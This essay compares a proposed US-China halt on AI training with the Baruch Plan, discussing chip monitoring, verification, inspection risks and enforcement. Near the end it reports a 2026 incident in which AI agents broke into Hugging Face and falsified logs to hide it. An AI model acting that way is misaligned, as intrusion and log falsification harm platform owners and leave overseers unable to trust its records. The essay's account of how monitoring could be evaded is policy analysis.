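A worldwide halt on AI would need both the United States and China, much as the Baruch Plan needed the Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

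Those two years are an advantage over 1946 because the founders could use them to bring in other states. They would also have more to bargain with than Baruch had. Many countries had uranium deposits, whereas a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate the supply of advanced chips. The founders could offer chips for permitted uses and withhold them from states that stayed out. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" plan, which Hatz describes, is based on a similar exchange, in which members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict non-members' access to essential supplies.

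This pressure might work on a middle-sized country that buys its chips abroad. It would work less well on China, which is building its own supply, and hardly at all on the United States. Each also has reason to think a halt would favour the other. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan, since China could catch up to the ceiling while American companies waited there. A Chinese planner might notice instead that American companies would keep their better models and larger stock of chips. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, concluded that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals.

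Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to accept a halt. Little had changed by September 2026, when David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that China had "already rejected" slowing down, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said that week that the need for cooperation was growing, but he was recommending more dialogue, which is much less than a halt.

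### What monitoring chips could show

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted to make any unauthorised uranium mine a violation, whatever the ore was for. Scher and colleagues would treat AI chips the same way, barring anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. An inspector who found a larger group in an unmonitored warehouse would not have to work out what the owner intended to do with them.

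Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion in 2026 that this is feasible, because the largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from satellites. He pointed out that the Federation of American Scientists had followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available images. Such images show a site's location and rough size, but not what its chips are computing.

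A violation could also take place at a far smaller site than those Miotti had in mind. Suppose that each hidden chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do in good conditions. The table shows how long it would take to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. The last column allows for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, or to 1/27 after three years.

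| Hidden chips | Cost at 2025 prices | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach the same ability three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | About two years | About 27 days |
| 1,000 | $31 million | About 12 days | About 10 hours |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | Under 3 hours | About 6 minutes |

A thousand chips would need only a megawatt or two of electricity and could sit in an ordinary industrial building. Satellites can give good assurance against the largest secret projects, but they can't enforce a ceiling this low. To enforce it, governments would need sales records, tips from employees, intelligence and challenge inspections, all of which Scher and colleagues include. Tracking new chips from the factory is easier than finding those already sold. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding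 chips. The majority on the UN Atomic Energy Commission had the same worry about undeclared mines in 1947.

At a declared data centre, inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices in the chips will eventually report which is happening. But remote checks are still at an early stage, and an owner might defeat them just by not updating a chip's software. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access at first, which is much closer to the resident staff of the American plan of 1946 than to the periodic visits Gromyko offered.

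In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) see a deeper difficulty, which is that no instrument can show whether an AI system will do something harmful. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, rely on physical measurements that experts from both sides can check. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for working out what happens inside AI models do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

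This objection counts against some agreements more than others. Outsiders can in principle check whether a country has kept to a limit on training, because chips, electricity and arithmetic operations are physical quantities that can be measured. They would find it much harder to check a promise that no model will help to make a biological weapon. Sisson and Jiang's red lines may be the hardest to verify, because a cyberattack can look the same whether or not a person approved it. Sacks told Fox News that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He was largely right about promises like these, but he overstated the difficulty of verifying a limit on very large data centres.

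Monitoring chips would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants rejected a similar system partly because it meant keeping track of scientists, even though the work they wanted to control needed large plants. Research on algorithms could be harder to monitor, since it may need only one person with an idea and a small computer to test it on.

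### What inspection would expose

Jane Vaynman, who helped develop the model of the inspection trade-off, later worked with Tristan Volpe on technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Their paper *Dual Use Deception* (2023) argues that two features of such a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors need a much closer look. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy depend on the technology, since close inspection of a widely used technology reveals more secrets. Agreements are hardest when military and civilian uses look the same and the technology is widely used.

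Civil and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but a country has few of them and can keep them away from its other secrets. Military AI appears to be both hard to distinguish from civil AI and hard to isolate from other secrets. The same chips can train a weather model or targeting software, and one data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the army. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American military programme that uses AI to sort information for commanders and aims, among other things, to include nuclear command and communications systems. Inspectors who examined the programme's computers would be close to some of the country's most valuable secrets.

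Negotiators can make this easier by choosing carefully what to ban. Under Scher and colleagues' limits, inspectors would only need to know whether somebody was training a large new model. An army's existing models would count the same as a bank's, so inspectors would not need to separate military from civilian work. A device that detected large new training runs would reveal little else. Similarly, the neutron detector showed which missile was present without inspectors having to take the warhead apart.

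Until such a device exists for AI chips, inspectors would need to be near the machines, and Scher and colleagues admit that this could leak sensitive information. The leak could be worse than at a missile base, where an inspector might learn where the missiles are but could not take one. Someone with access to an AI company's computers might help steal a model's weights, which would give the thief the whole model. Washington already accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract the abilities of American systems, according to the Associated Press. American companies would therefore probably resist Chinese inspectors even if their government agreed to admit them.

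A study by Jeffrey Ding suggests that trust matters more as the technology becomes more complex. According to Hatz, Ding examined American attempts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex methods required experts to work closely together, and each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI safety methods may be at least as complex. A level of inspection that is both safe and adequate may therefore exist for a few dozen very large civilian data centres, but it is much harder to imagine one for military networks or for every building that could hold a thousand chips.

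### Which steps come first

The American plan of 1946 asked the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits years before the United States gave up its bombs. A halt on AI training would also require early disclosure, though it looks fairer because both countries could stop on the same day and neither would have to destroy anything. Inspectors cannot monitor a chip until they know where it is, so each country would have to reveal its data centres before it knew whether the other would keep the agreement. A Chinese company with smuggled chips would have to declare them to inspectors who answered partly to the government that had tried to stop the sale.

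Either country could also restart training quickly, since it would still have its chips and engineers. This makes stopping less risky, because a government loses little if the other side backs out early, but it also makes the agreement easier to abandon. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to keep the benefits of existing AI, and accept that a violator might move fast.

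Scher and colleagues propose to build up to the full agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building measures and greater transparency. General Groves thought the stages of atomic control would take at least five years. A delay that long would make the AI agreement's thresholds ineffective if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the level at which the agreement requires any approval. Governments could lower the thresholds, but they would then have to look for much smaller groups of chips. The early stages would therefore have to include some limits on research or move much faster than the atomic talks did.

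The dialogue between Washington and Beijing is at most a first stage. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue has no means of verification or enforcement, and compares it with the voluntary measures of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it to prevent misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two navies agreed on rules to avoid incidents at sea. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open centres for exchanging warnings, and in 2013 they extended the centres' role to cyber incidents.

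These measures did not require either government to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, so they avoided the problem of who goes first. They are also easy to drop, and in 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement of this type. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two countries should not approach their AI talks as arms control, and even an agreement on red lines is more than the next phase can achieve.

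A hotline for AI would also have to be faster than the existing military one. Sisson and Jiang worry that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the interference was an attack. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University quoted in the same Straits Times article, has written that Chinese officials will not talk to Americans in a crisis until their leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

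### Punishing a great power

Scher and colleagues propose responding to a violation with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and then, if necessary, with whatever other means states have to disrupt the prohibited work. They expect members to use export controls mainly against states outside the agreement, but a violation by a founding member would be harder to deal with.

Suppose that China expels the inspectors from a declared data centre with 100,000 chips. The expulsion would serve as a warning, much as the seizure of a plutonium plant would have. China could veto any action in the Security Council, and in the Executive Council if it has a veto there too. But the United States could still cut off supplies, sabotage the data centre or restart its own training. Removing the veto would not change that choice, just as Acheson thought it would not have under the Baruch Plan.

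The United States would have less time to make it than the year or so that the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had counted on. By the same arithmetic as before, the data centre would pass the legal limit in under three hours and could complete a training run a thousand times larger than the limit in about four months. Nobody knows how large a run would produce a dangerous system, so the time left for a response can't be predicted. Bombing the data centre might also come too late, because the violator could copy a finished model to another site, which is impossible with a plutonium plant.

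Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed relying on sabotage without any treaty. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tried to dominate through superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. No council has to vote on the sabotage, so no state can veto it. Baum and colleagues, whom Hatz also discusses, took nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear deterrence. They suggested that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

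The two ideas conflict. If China would retaliate for an attack on a data centre, the United States will hesitate to sabotage one, and the threat meant to prevent a race becomes less believable. Regular sabotage would also make Sisson and Jiang's problem worse, because a government whose systems suddenly failed would have to decide whether the cause was an accident, a permitted act of enforcement or the start of a war.

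### The case against the comparison

Governments built the atomic bomb, while private companies are building advanced AI and competing for customers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says no technology of such importance has been developed this way before. A government that signs an AI treaty promises to control firms whose work it may not fully understand. Those firms will be domestic opponents of any treaty, but a determined government can probably overrule them. Miotti writes in Persuasion that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and that the company had to disable both.

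AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Hatz found that, for this reason, scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, although they accept it for military applications. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants also tried to protect civilian uses of nuclear technology in 1946, but there were no atomic power stations then, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use AI. A limit on AI will therefore have many more opponents than a limit on nuclear technology had in 1946, unless it leaves existing uses alone, as Scher and colleagues' draft does.

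Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, add that nuclear weapons are physical and need large factories, whereas AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. This is compatible with Miotti's description of city-sized power demands because the two accounts concern different stages. A company needs an enormous plant to train a leading model for the first time, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Nuclear controls depend on the fact that stolen plutonium can't be copied, and no AI treaty can rely on such a limit once a model is public.

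AI also develops faster. Nuclear weapons developed over decades, so a treaty could take years to negotiate without becoming obsolete. In AI, a single invention can undermine the calculations behind an agreement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given ability about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of progress at once. Miotti thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years as chips and algorithms improve.

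In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, whereas several American and Chinese companies now compete closely in AI. In a model that Hatz summarises, Stafford and colleagues found that a race is particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched, and that spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. For a treaty, however, a smaller gap may help. Much of the trouble over stages in 1946 arose because only one side had bombs to give up. Two countries with comparable models and data centres could make comparable concessions, although the American lead in chips means the United States and China are not yet evenly matched.

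Finally, everyone at the UN in 1946 knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima. Asia Society's roadmap predicts that AI will have no "Trinity Moment", a reference to the first atomic test, to focus both sides' attention. There have been alarming incidents, but people can still disagree about whether they are early signs of a catastrophe or ordinary failures that engineers will fix. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 and falsified logs to try to hide it. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly led to a war between the United States and China that spring. Even a shared shock is not enough on its own, since Hiroshima did not produce an agreement.

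Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ, it helps to know why before anyone tries it. The early proposals also show that governments once seriously discussed handing a dangerous technology to an international body. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived that idea for AI, while admitting how much sovereignty states would have to give up. These are good reasons to study the case, but they give little support to proposals that copy a nuclear institution because it worked, since the IAEA worked partly by exempting the states that an AI agency would most need to cover.

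### Whether both sides must feel vulnerable first

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty after failing to agree on the Baruch Plan because, by 1968, each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in restraint.

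The timing of the nuclear agreements suggests that the two sides reached them because each had come to fear a nuclear war. The hotline and the partial test ban both followed within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and the limits on missile defences and launchers came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had built up its own missile force. The two sides did not have to be equal, since the United States still had many more warheads in 1963. But the same fear existed in other years without producing an agreement, so it may be necessary but not sufficient.

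With AI, leaders could fear the technology as well as their rival. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued before the September summit that losing control of AI systems would endanger Americans and Chinese alike. If leaders believed this, cheating would be less tempting, because the cheat might lose control of its own system. In the earlier worked example of Coe and Vaynman's condition, if the value of successful cheating fell from 60 to 30, monitoring would have to catch only 11 per cent of failed attempts instead of 44 per cent, and inspectors could do that with far less access.

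Leaders do not yet seem to believe it. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and a government that sees AI mainly as a prize will want strict inspection of its rival and little of itself. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk of human extinction at around 10 per cent, and they think political will would follow if leaders understood that risk. They may be right, but Soviet and American leaders understood what atomic bombs could do, and each side still preferred having them to trusting the other.

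Supporters of a halt also cannot safely wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. Scher and colleagues want training to stop before anyone has built a dangerous system, because governments would otherwise also have to control its everyday use, which would require more intrusive inspection. A crisis might frighten Washington and Beijing into an agreement, but the model that caused it would still exist, and somebody might already have copied it.
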